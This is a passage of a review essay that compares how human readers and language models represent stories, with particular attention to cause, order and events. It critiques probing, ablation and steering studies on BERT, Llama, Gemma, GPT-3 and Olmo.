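Here B is the actual outcome and B′ is the outcome in the imagined scene.

They tested this with films of colliding billiard balls. Ball A hit ball B, which then went through a gate or missed it, and viewers rated how much A had caused the result. When B went through, ratings were higher the more likely it was that B would have missed without the collision. In an eye-tracking study published in 2017, viewers asked to judge causes looked along the path B would have taken without A. No ball travelled along that path, so their eye movements are unusually direct evidence that they were imagining what would have happened without A.

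Suppose a full bucket stood on a wobbly stool in Dana's kitchen, and would have had a 70% chance of tipping over if the pipe had held. The noise of the burst woke Dana's brother, who moved the bucket to safety. Without the burst, the floor would have been dry only 30% of the time, so the formula gives the burst a score of 0.3. Most people would still say that the burst made the floor wet, because the water came from the pipe. The simple yes-or-no test has the same problem. If the bucket had been certain to tip, the test would give no arrow from the burst to the floor. Gerstenberg and colleagues later added a second measure, which depends on whether the cause changed *how* the outcome came about.

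Viewers of the films can see where a billiard ball is heading. But a reader who imagines that the pipe had not failed has to decide what else about that night would stay the same, and the films can't show how readers decide this.

### Scrambled stories

If readers rebuild the situation, they should be able to do so even when the text is scrambled. Georgiou, Can and colleagues (2024) tested this online in *Large-Scale Study of Human Memory for Meaningful Narratives*. They used eight stories of 18 to 130 clauses, modelled on accounts of dramatic personal experiences that the linguist William Labov had collected. About 200 people read each story. Half retold it, and the other half judged whether individual clauses had been in it. GPT-4 wrote new versions of the stories, invented false clauses for the recognition test and scored the retellings. Its estimates of how often people recalled each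 clause correlated at 0.94 with the average of three human scorers.

People sometimes recognise a clause only by guessing, so the researchers corrected for that. If P_h is the share of true clauses that people accept and P_f the share of false ones, the fraction of the story they have retained is

M/L = (P_h − P_f) / (1 − P_f),

where L is the number of clauses in the story and M the number retained. Someone who accepts 80% of the true clauses and 20% of the false ones has retained 75% of the story, because guessing accounts for the rest.

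Other participants read the clauses in random order. They recognised clauses nearly as well as people who had read the intact story, but recalled far fewer. Their recall followed the order of the original story more closely than the order they had read. They had never seen the original, so they must have worked out its order from the clauses.

It isn't clear which clues participants used. The intact stories seem mostly to follow the order of events, so words like "then", knowledge of how such incidents go, and links between causes and effects would all give roughly the same order. It is also unclear whether participants sorted the events while reading or only when retelling them. The instructions implied that they should recall a story, which may have encouraged them to make one. They recalled less from scrambled stories than people recall from random lists of words. Georgiou and colleagues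 suggest that participants suppressed clauses that didn't fit a coherent account.

Even so, the result suggests that people need little grasp of how events fit together to recognise a clause, but a lot to retell the story. It also provides a human comparison for the work of Pink and colleagues, who gave a shuffled novel to Llama but not to people. The comparison is loose, because Llama had to report the shuffled order, whereas these participants were free to restore the original order.

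### One-way neurons and reversible equations

Angus Fletcher, a literary scholar, thinks that causes are exactly what computers can't represent. He published what he called a logical proof in the journal *Narrative* in 2021 and defended it for general readers in Nautilus' *Why Computers Will Never Write Good Novels*. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Neurons pass signals in one direction. A connection from neuron A to neuron Z is therefore a one-way link, and this is how the brain thinks "A causes Z".
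2. A computer's arithmetic logic unit, the circuit that does its calculations, combines ones and zeros with AND, OR and NOT. Its operations amount to equations, and "A equals Z" means the same as "Z equals A".
3. The nearest that a computer can get to a cause is therefore a correlation. It can learn that people who buy toothpaste also buy toothbrushes, but not that they buy both because they want clean teeth.
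4. Stories are chains of causes, so computers can neither read nor write them.

Fletcher treats brains as machines, and he accepts that some future technology other than the electronic computer might handle narrative.

Chun and Elkins (2022), who use AI to study narrative and have published on transformers that generate language, responded in the same journal. Fletcher replied with an article, claiming in its title that AI will never do what people imagine it can. The exchange exasperated William Benzon, who in 1976 had proposed a computer that could read Shakespeare. Benzon (2022) sides with neither camp and argues in *Can computers do narrative?* that nobody yet understands narrative well enough, in brains or in computers, for such debates to make progress.

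Parts of Fletcher's argument can be checked without that understanding. The premise about equations is wrong even for the circuits. An OR gate outputs 1 if either of its inputs is 1, so nobody can tell from an output of 1 which input was responsible. Signals also pass through it only from input to output, much as they do through a neuron.

Two of Fletcher's three operations are enough to write down the causes in Dana's kitchen:

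floor wet = pipe bursts OR bucket tips

Dana slips = floor wet AND Dana walks in

A computer treats each line as an instruction to work out the right-hand side and store the result on the left. Suppose the pipe bursts, the bucket stays upright and Dana walks in. The floor is wet and she slips. Replacing the first line with "floor wet = 0" represents someone mopping up. Dana no longer slips, but the pipe is still burst. Setting "pipe bursts" to 0 instead represents a night in which the pipe held, so the floor stays dry and Dana doesn't slip. Trabasso and van den Broek applied this test to stories, and a few logic gates can run it.

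Fletcher responds to examples like this by accepting that Pearl's causal calculus works but arguing that human brains have to perform some of its core functions. A person did choose the two lines above. This shifts the question from what gates can compute to whether a machine can learn such a model for itself, which doesn't depend on how the gates are designed.

The premise about neurons has a similar problem. A link from "clock strikes" to "pipe bursts" would also run in one direction, but the clock didn't cause the burst. People also reason from effects to causes, as when they find a wet floor and look for a leak. Fletcher himself writes that a computer's parts work by cause and effect, but that this doesn't mean it can think in causes. The same applies to neurons, since their one-way firing is also a fact about mechanics. To find out whether readers track causes, psychologists timed people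 as they read, rather than looking at the direction in which neurons fire.

Pearl's views also give Fletcher less support than the argument needs. According to Butkus (2025), Pearl argued in 2018 that networks trained to predict will always be limited in their causal reasoning. That argument covers what a network can learn from its training, but not what other programs on the same chips could do. In the interview *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, Pearl expects artificial general intelligence to have regret and responsibility, implemented with counterfactual logic.

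Butkus tested the claim about training. He decoded a causal model, a set of equations like the two for Dana's kitchen, from the residual stream of a network trained to predict. When he edited the activations to change the decoded model, the network's output changed in predictable ways. He concludes only that networks trained to predict passively observed data may discover causal models and learn to use them. One such network is enough to undermine a proof that no computer could do this, but it doesn't establish that language models represent the causes in ordinary stories. Language models can store one-way links in their asymmetric weights, but experiments are needed to determine whether they use those weights to represent causes.

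Elkins, one of Fletcher's critics, has since come closer to his view of what is hard for machines, though not to his explanation. Her *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?* (2026) argues that models trained on huge amounts of fiction still have difficulty writing it. The first of her three reasons is what she calls narrative causation, the logic by which events in a plot follow from one another. She describes it as a challenge for current architectures, so later ones may overcome it.

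## Stories in the activations, compared with human comprehension

Psychologists can't observe a reader's situation model, so they infer it from what she remembers and how long she takes to read a sentence. Researchers can ask a language model similar questions and also examine its activations. The model can therefore resemble people in behaviour, if it gives similar answers, or in representation, if its activations relate the events of a story the way a reader's mind does. Neither guarantees the other, because a model might answer correctly by completing a familiar phrase, or represent a story well and still answer badly.

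### Words about time, place and cause

In *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?*, Bei, Chun and colleagues (2026) looked for four categories close to the dimensions on which readers are thought to index events. They labelled 5,088 words and short phrases from the first five chapters of *Pride and Prejudice* with ChatGPT, then checked every label by hand. They trained a linear probe on the last layer of BERT to sort these items into the four categories and "others".

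| Category | Test items | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 54 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Space | 41 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Causality | 8 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Character | 353 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Others | 1,071 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Precision is the share of the probe's assignments to a category that are correct, recall is the share of the category's items that the probe found, and F1 combines the two. For causality, the probe found six of the eight causal items in the test set and wrongly included about six others.

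The dataset has only 25 causality items: "for" eleven times, "therefore" six times, "because" three times, "since" twice, and "consequently", "thereby" and "so" once each. These words signal an explanation rather than name a cause or effect, and the probe can label them without identifying what explains what. Dana's fourteen-word story contains none of them, so it has no causality under this labelling, although readers infer two causal links from it.

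The probe did have to tell the causal "for" from other uses of the word, which takes some context. But the labels are inconsistent. "For" counts as causal in "what an establishment it would be for one of them" but not in "What a fine thing for our girls".

Overall, the probe was 94% accurate, compared with 47% for a control probe on random vectors. That control is easy to beat, because each occurrence of a word got a new random vector, so the control probe couldn't recognise the word "because". Always answering "others" would be 70% accurate. A probe that used only each word's identity and part of speech would be a better comparison, and Bei and colleagues plan to test one based on part of speech.

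### Components that respond to stories

In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) looked for parts of a model that respond to stories in general. They define a text's *narrativity* as the average of its ratings, from 1 to 5, for agency (following one or two consistent characters), event sequencing (things happening one after another) and world building (letting a reader imagine being there). They used short passages from eighteen genres, ranging from fairy tales and novels to legal contracts and scientific abstracts.

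Three language models rated 13,530 passages. The researchers then selected every attention head, MLP neuron and sparse autoencoder feature whose average activity had a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with narrativity. In Llama-3.1-8B this gave 1,211 features, about 0.1% of the total. To test the selection, they used 394 other passages that trained people had rated. They set the selected features to zero and measured the increase in the model's prediction error on each passage,

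ΔL = L(features removed) − L(original).

Removing the features tended to do more harm to texts with higher narrativity. In Llama, the correlation between ΔL and narrativity was 0.84, compared with 0.04 when the same number of random features were removed. Gemma-2-2B (0.86 against 0.07) and GPT-2 (0.83 against 0.01) gave similar results. The correlations for neurons ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and those for attention heads never exceeded 0.27.

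Part of this result follows from how the features were chosen. Setting a feature to zero changes nothing in a text where it was already inactive, so removing the features that are most active in stories should do the most harm to stories. Random features are a weak control because most features are inactive most of the time. Features that track some other difference between novels and contracts, such as the past tense, would have been a stronger control. Some of the selected features may well track such differences. One Gemma feature's activity had a correlation of 0.86 with narrativity, but its automated description was "punctuation and sentence endings".

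The effects on the models' writing are better evidence. Liu and colleagues prompted Gemma and Llama for a story or an explanation on each of 90 topics, in five wordings, and had two other language models rate the results. Removing the selected features lowered Llama's average scores by 1.0 to 1.5 points, compared with about 0.1 or less for random features. Without the selected features, a model asked for a story could write something more like an explanation.

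They also tested whether the features help models understand stories. In one task, the model chose the coherent ending for a four-sentence story. Removing the features reduced Gemma's accuracy in English by 9.1 percentage points more than random removal did, and Llama's by 6.4 points more. Gemma also did worse in Russian, Chinese and Hindi, but Llama showed no significant loss in those languages. On questions about the causes and effects of events in personal blogs, the extra losses were smaller, at 2.8 points for Gemma and 1.6 for Llama.

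On the control task, a set of elementary science questions, removing the features did no more harm than removing features at random. So the features don't support every kind of reasoning. But they are probably less active on science questions, so removing them could do little harm there. A better control would follow the same stories with a question that doesn't require understanding the plot, such as how many people are named in the passage.

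### Why removing characters removes events

Liu and colleagues matched each feature to the rating that correlated best with its activity, then removed each of the three groups separately. The table gives the resulting scores for Llama's stories, calculated from the reported averages and changes. It also includes unaltered explanations for comparison.

| Features removed | Agency | Event sequencing | World building |
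|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.05 | 3.27 | 3.28 |
| Agency (416) | 1.67 | 1.25 | 1.71 |
| Event (414) | 3.06 | 1.68 | 2.37 |
| World (381) | 3.60 | 2.63 | 2.84 |
| None, explanation requested | 1.78 | 1.49 | 1.96 |

Removing the agency features harmed event sequencing more than removing the event features did. Group size can't explain this, since the two groups are almost the same size in Llama. Liu and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models' implicit theory of narrative centres on agents, but they didn't test a mechanism.

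The table suggests a simpler account. Without its agency features, Llama scores about as low on all three ratings as it does when asked for an explanation. It seems to have stopped writing stories, and a text that isn't a story has few events to put in sequence. Given a prompt about repairing a bicycle, it wrote that the task "requires patience" and began listing steps. Without its event features, it still wrote about a boy named John who had a flat tyre and wanted to go to the park, but hardly anything happened to him. An experimenter could test this account by supplying a first sentence that includes a character, then removing the agency features. If event sequencing recovered, the features would matter mainly for choosing the kind of text.

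The ratings also overlap. The instructions for event sequencing ask whether the actions can be "experienced", which is hard without somebody to experience them.

This overlap may also explain why the world-building features had the weakest effects. Under the instructions, a barely described world can score highly if the actions feel as if they happen somewhere. Removing the scenery should therefore lower a story's score only a little if the characters and events remain, while removing the characters should lower it a lot. Llama's bicycle story still scored 4 for world building without the world features. The number of features doesn't explain the weak effects, because removing Gemma's 964 world features affected most ratings less than removing its 549 event features. Alternatively, a setting may depend mostly on ordinary nouns such as "kitchen", which other features represent.

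World building here means vividness and unity, not location, so this result doesn't bear on the finding that readers don't closely track space unless someone asks them to. Event sequencing doesn't measure whether a model has the order right either, since the instructions allow events to appear out of order. These experiments show that certain features help a model write about people to whom things happen, but not that any feature represents the burst as earlier than the wet floor, or as its cause.

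### A story's mood, sentence by sentence

An average over a whole passage can't show how a representation changes as the story unfolds. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, followed Llama-3.1-8B through short synthetic stories one sentence at a time. After each sentence they asked it to rate the story so far from 0 to 10 for happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust. If P(i) is the probability the model gives to the rating i, its score is

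y = (1/10) Σ i P(i).

The six scores for each sentence make a point in a six-dimensional space, and the points for successive sentences make a path. In one story, the hero falls into a hole, finds frightened creatures trapped further down and rescues them. The story's path starts in a happy region, moves towards a sad one and returns.

Bigelow and colleagues describe these points as the model's beliefs, which overstates what y can show. A model that puts all its probability on a rating of 5 and one that splits it equally between 0 and 10 both score 0.5. Shai and colleagues used hidden Markov processes in which each belief was a known set of probabilities, so they could check the activations against the right answer. Bigelow and colleagues could check them only against the model's own rating.

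Linear probes could predict these ratings from activations at the end of each sentence, in runs that included no question about emotions. The typical error was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then used UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions, to make one map from the ratings and another from the activations. The distances between the six emotions on one map correlated with those on the other at 0.92.

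The human comparison comes from a 1977 study in which people rated emotion words for how pleasant and how arousing they were. Distances between emotions in that study correlated at 0.93 with distances on the map of the model's ratings. This is one of the few comparisons of geometry rather than answers, but it is narrow. Six emotions give only 15 distances, and the people rated single words, so nobody knows whether readers' feelings would follow the same path through a story. Word statistics might also produce a similar arrangement, because "sadness" and "anger" probably occur in similar texts. A comparison with fixed word vectors, which Barenholtz used for maps and dates, would be a useful check.

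To test whether the model uses these representations, Bigelow and colleagues added directions for particular emotions to the activations and asked for the ratings again. Adding a probe's direction at a single layer did almost nothing because later layers undid the change, as sometimes happened with edits to Othello boards. Adding it at seven layers worked, as did editing a single layer along the difference between the average activations for two contrasting sets of texts.

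Steering towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. In general, steering towards one emotion raised the rating for another more when the two were closer on the map (a correlation of 0.65). A direction that simply raised every rating wouldn't produce that pattern. The result for genres was similar but weaker (0.42).

The interventions therefore changed how the model judged a story's mood or genre, but the experiments didn't test whether they changed the model's account of what happened, in what order, or why. The ratings also apply to the story as a whole, so they can't distinguish Dana's feelings about her fall from those of a brother who finds it funny.

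### The vegetarian and the cheeseburger

*Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025) reports a test of language models on pairs of coherent and incoherent stories. The incoherent ones contained contradictions like the vegetarian's hamburger, which slowed human readers down. Probes reliably distinguished the two kinds using the models' internal representations. But when the researchers asked the models to rate the stories, the ratings didn't separate the two kinds well under any of several prompts. Models that reason in writing before they answer had the same problem.

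The models were also more sensitive to an event that contradicts its setting, such as a rainy day in the desert, than to a character acting against an established trait. The researchers suggest that models rely more on what is typical in the world than on what the story has established. That fits the trouble models had with stories whose causes contradicted common knowledge.

The gap between probes and ratings resembles the one Ding and Zhang reported for causal questions and calls for similar caution. A language model has to compute how probable each word is, so its activations should contain information about how surprising a word is. A probe could separate many of these stories by detecting an unexpected word, without any representation of Mary's diet. A useful control would make Mary's brother the vegetarian instead of Mary. The words would be nearly the same, but Mary's cheeseburger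 would no longer contradict the rest of the story.

The comparison with people also mixes two kinds of measure. Reading times can show an effect that readers may not notice or report, so they are closer to a probe than to a rating. To tell whether people and models differ, researchers would need to collect ratings from both.

### Where one event ends

*Large language models can segment narrative events similarly to humans* (Michelmann, Norman and colleagues, 2023) was an early comparison of how GPT-3 and people divide stories into events. GPT-3 copied out three spoken stories, starting a new line whenever a new event began. Human listeners had pressed a key whenever they heard a new event begin, and moments when many of them pressed it counted as the consensus.

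The researchers measured disagreement as the share of sentence breaks that one list marked as a boundary and the other didn't. For "Pieman", a seven-and-a-half-minute story heard by 205 listeners, GPT-3 found 23 events. The consensus had 19 boundaries on the first hearing and 20 on the second. GPT-3's disagreement with the consensus was 0.255 on the first hearing, significantly less than when the researchers shuffled the sentences. Over repeated runs it averaged 0.261, while individual listeners averaged 0.281.

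GPT-3 came closer to the consensus than the average listener did, but the distance measure makes this less impressive. The distances for "Pieman" are all close to whole multiples of 1/94, so there were probably 94 sentence breaks. Somebody who marked no boundaries would then be wrong only at the 19 consensus boundaries, a distance of about 0.20, which is closer to the consensus than either GPT-3 or the average listener. Individual listeners marked from 3 to 86 boundaries, and those who marked many were bound to be far from the consensus.

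The comparison with shuffled sentences is fairer because it keeps the number of boundaries the same. On the same assumption, about nine of GPT-3's boundaries matched the consensus, compared with four or five expected by chance, so the agreement was real but modest. In the two longer stories, GPT-3 marked far too many events, 88 instead of 43 and 139 instead of 30. Asking for "long" events reduced the counts to 59 and 76.

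Michelmann and colleagues also compared the probability GPT-3 gave to a new line with the share of listeners who pressed the key at each moment. The correlation was between 0.31 and 0.37 for "Pieman" but only about 0.1 for the story with the next largest group of listeners. Unlike people hearing a story for the first time, GPT-3 could read past a boundary before marking it.

Event segmentation theory ties the boundaries people perceive between events to failed predictions, so a network trained to predict words might be a natural model of that perception. However, GPT-3 was prompted to mark boundaries, so its answers don't show whether it divides a story into events when it is only predicting the next word.

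### "Was washing" and "washed"

The form of a verb can affect what readers take to be a cause. If Dana's brother *mopped* the floor before she came in, a wet floor is a poor explanation for her fall. If he *was mopping* it, the floor may still have been wet. Linguists call this difference aspect. The perfective "mopped" presents the action as complete, while the imperfective "was mopping" presents it as ongoing.

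Some of the researchers behind the cheeseburger study had already tested aspect on seven models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B. *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (De Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) reused sixteen stories from research on people, with a version of each story for every verb form. The models answered thirty variants of every prompt. First, the models judged whether a short phrase was true of the story. The table gives the share of expected answers.

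| Verb in the story | Phrase | Expected | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena ran down the stairs | Lena downstairs | True | 88% | 88% |
| Lena ran down the stairs | Lena not downstairs | False | 89% | 93% |
| Lena was running down the stairs | Lena downstairs | False | 35% | 61% |
| Lena was running down the stairs | Lena not downstairs | True | 18% | 71% |

The models mostly treated "was running" as if Lena had arrived. This persisted without the rest of the story, so the stories' unusual use of the imperfective can't be the whole explanation. The expected answers are debatable, though, because "was running" leaves open whether she got there. People gave the expected answer only 61% to 71% of the time.

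The researchers next tested for signs that an event stays active in memory. The models filled in the missing letters of a word that could be a noun from the critical sentence. People complete such words with the story's noun more often when the event is still ongoing. The researchers report that the models roughly followed this pattern near the critical sentence, but that the effect shrank by the end of the story. The averages in their appendix show the opposite pattern, with 49% for the completed verb and 41% for the ongoing one, so this result is hard to interpret. A transformer can also attend to any earlier word, so it needn't hold one in anything like human working memory.

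The last test was about causes. In one story, Rob either "was washing" the dishes (imperfective) or "washed" them (perfective). Alisha then watered the plants and started arranging flowers in a special vase. After several sentences about her bad day, the story continued, "Suddenly there was a loud noise," and the models had to explain the noise. They named the first event 35% of the time when its verb was imperfective and 17% when it was perfective. People also named it more often after the imperfective, but most of the models named it less often than people did. About a third of people named it even after the perfective. The larger models came closer to people for the imperfective.

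Aspect affects models and people similarly, but they differ in how often they give each cause. The difference isn't necessarily an error, because a falling vase is a good explanation. The scoring may also have exaggerated the difference, because the automated scorer had instructions to reject answers indicating that the first action was complete. It could therefore reject a model's answer that a stack of clean dishes had fallen over, even though that answer came from the first event. Unless the researchers who tested people used the same rule, this would lower the models' score after "washed" relative to people's.

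No model was close to people on all the tests, and the models that did best on causes weren't always the best at judging whether an action was complete. This pattern would be surprising if one human-like situation model produced all the answers.

### Who put the wine in the garage?

In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) asked when during training models learn to follow the facts of a story. They tested versions of the open Olmo2 and Pythia models saved during training. In one story, David stores some wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. The model completes sentences about where the wine was at the start and at the end, who put it in each place, and where David thinks it is. An answer counts as correct if the model gives the right word a higher probability than the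 wrong one.

Knowing what David believes requires knowing what happened while he was away, so questions about the facts should be easier than questions about his beliefs. In Olmo2 13B, the best of these models, accuracy on the factual questions generally improved earlier in training and reached a higher level. The Pythia models, which were trained on about a tenth as much text, stayed at chance on the belief questions regardless of size.

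Olmo2 13B could report where the object was at the start and at the end. These questions have different answers, so a preference for one place can't explain its success. The model also correctly named the person who moved the object to its final place, but it gave the same name when asked who had put the object in its starting place. A fixed preference for that character would produce both answers, so the correct one is weak evidence that the model tracked who did what.

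The word "thinks" caused further errors. When asked where Marta thinks the wine is, the model favoured the garage, although she had just moved the wine to the fridge. Rivière and colleagues conclude that the model's representation of the situation is partly coherent and surprisingly fragile.

People show almost the reverse pattern, since they seem to keep track of characters more readily than places. But the questions here were directly about places, and no people answered them alongside the models. The order in which the abilities appear also only loosely resembles a child's development, because the models needed far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime to score above chance on beliefs. And since all these results come from word probabilities, they can't show whether the models answer from one representation of the scene or from several separate habits.

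### Matching geometry to brain activity

Comparing representations directly requires richer data from people than their answers, and brain recordings are the obvious candidate. Michelmann and colleagues cite studies that found signs of event boundaries in brain scans, scalp electrical activity, and recordings from electrodes implanted in the brain. For "Pieman", listeners agreed more about the boundaries on a second hearing, and those boundaries matched the implanted-electrode recordings more closely. A researcher could therefore check whether the activations of a model that is only predicting words change sharply at the same sentences as brain activity does.

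Other studies have found that language models' activations correspond to brain activity during language comprehension. This general match could come from the meanings of single words, so it isn't evidence that models and people share a representation of events. Testing for a shared representation of cause requires stories that differ in little besides the causal link, such as the two versions of the story about Mark's bucket and the bonfire. If both people and models represent the causal link, brain activity and the model's activations at "the fire went out" should each differ between the versions by more than the change of verb explains.

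For longer stories, the researcher could measure how similar each pair of events is in the brain and in the model, then correlate the two sets of similarities. She would have to control for similar wording and for how close together the events appear in the text. In Dana's story with the church clock, the representation of the burst should then be more similar to that of the wet floor than to that of the clock, even though the clock struck just before the pipe burst.

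Even a perfect match between distances in a brain and distances in a transformer would not show which event caused the other, because the distance between two events is the same in either direction. To compare causal direction, a researcher would need a measure that changes when cause and effect swap places, such as how strongly reading about each event brings back the activity for the other.
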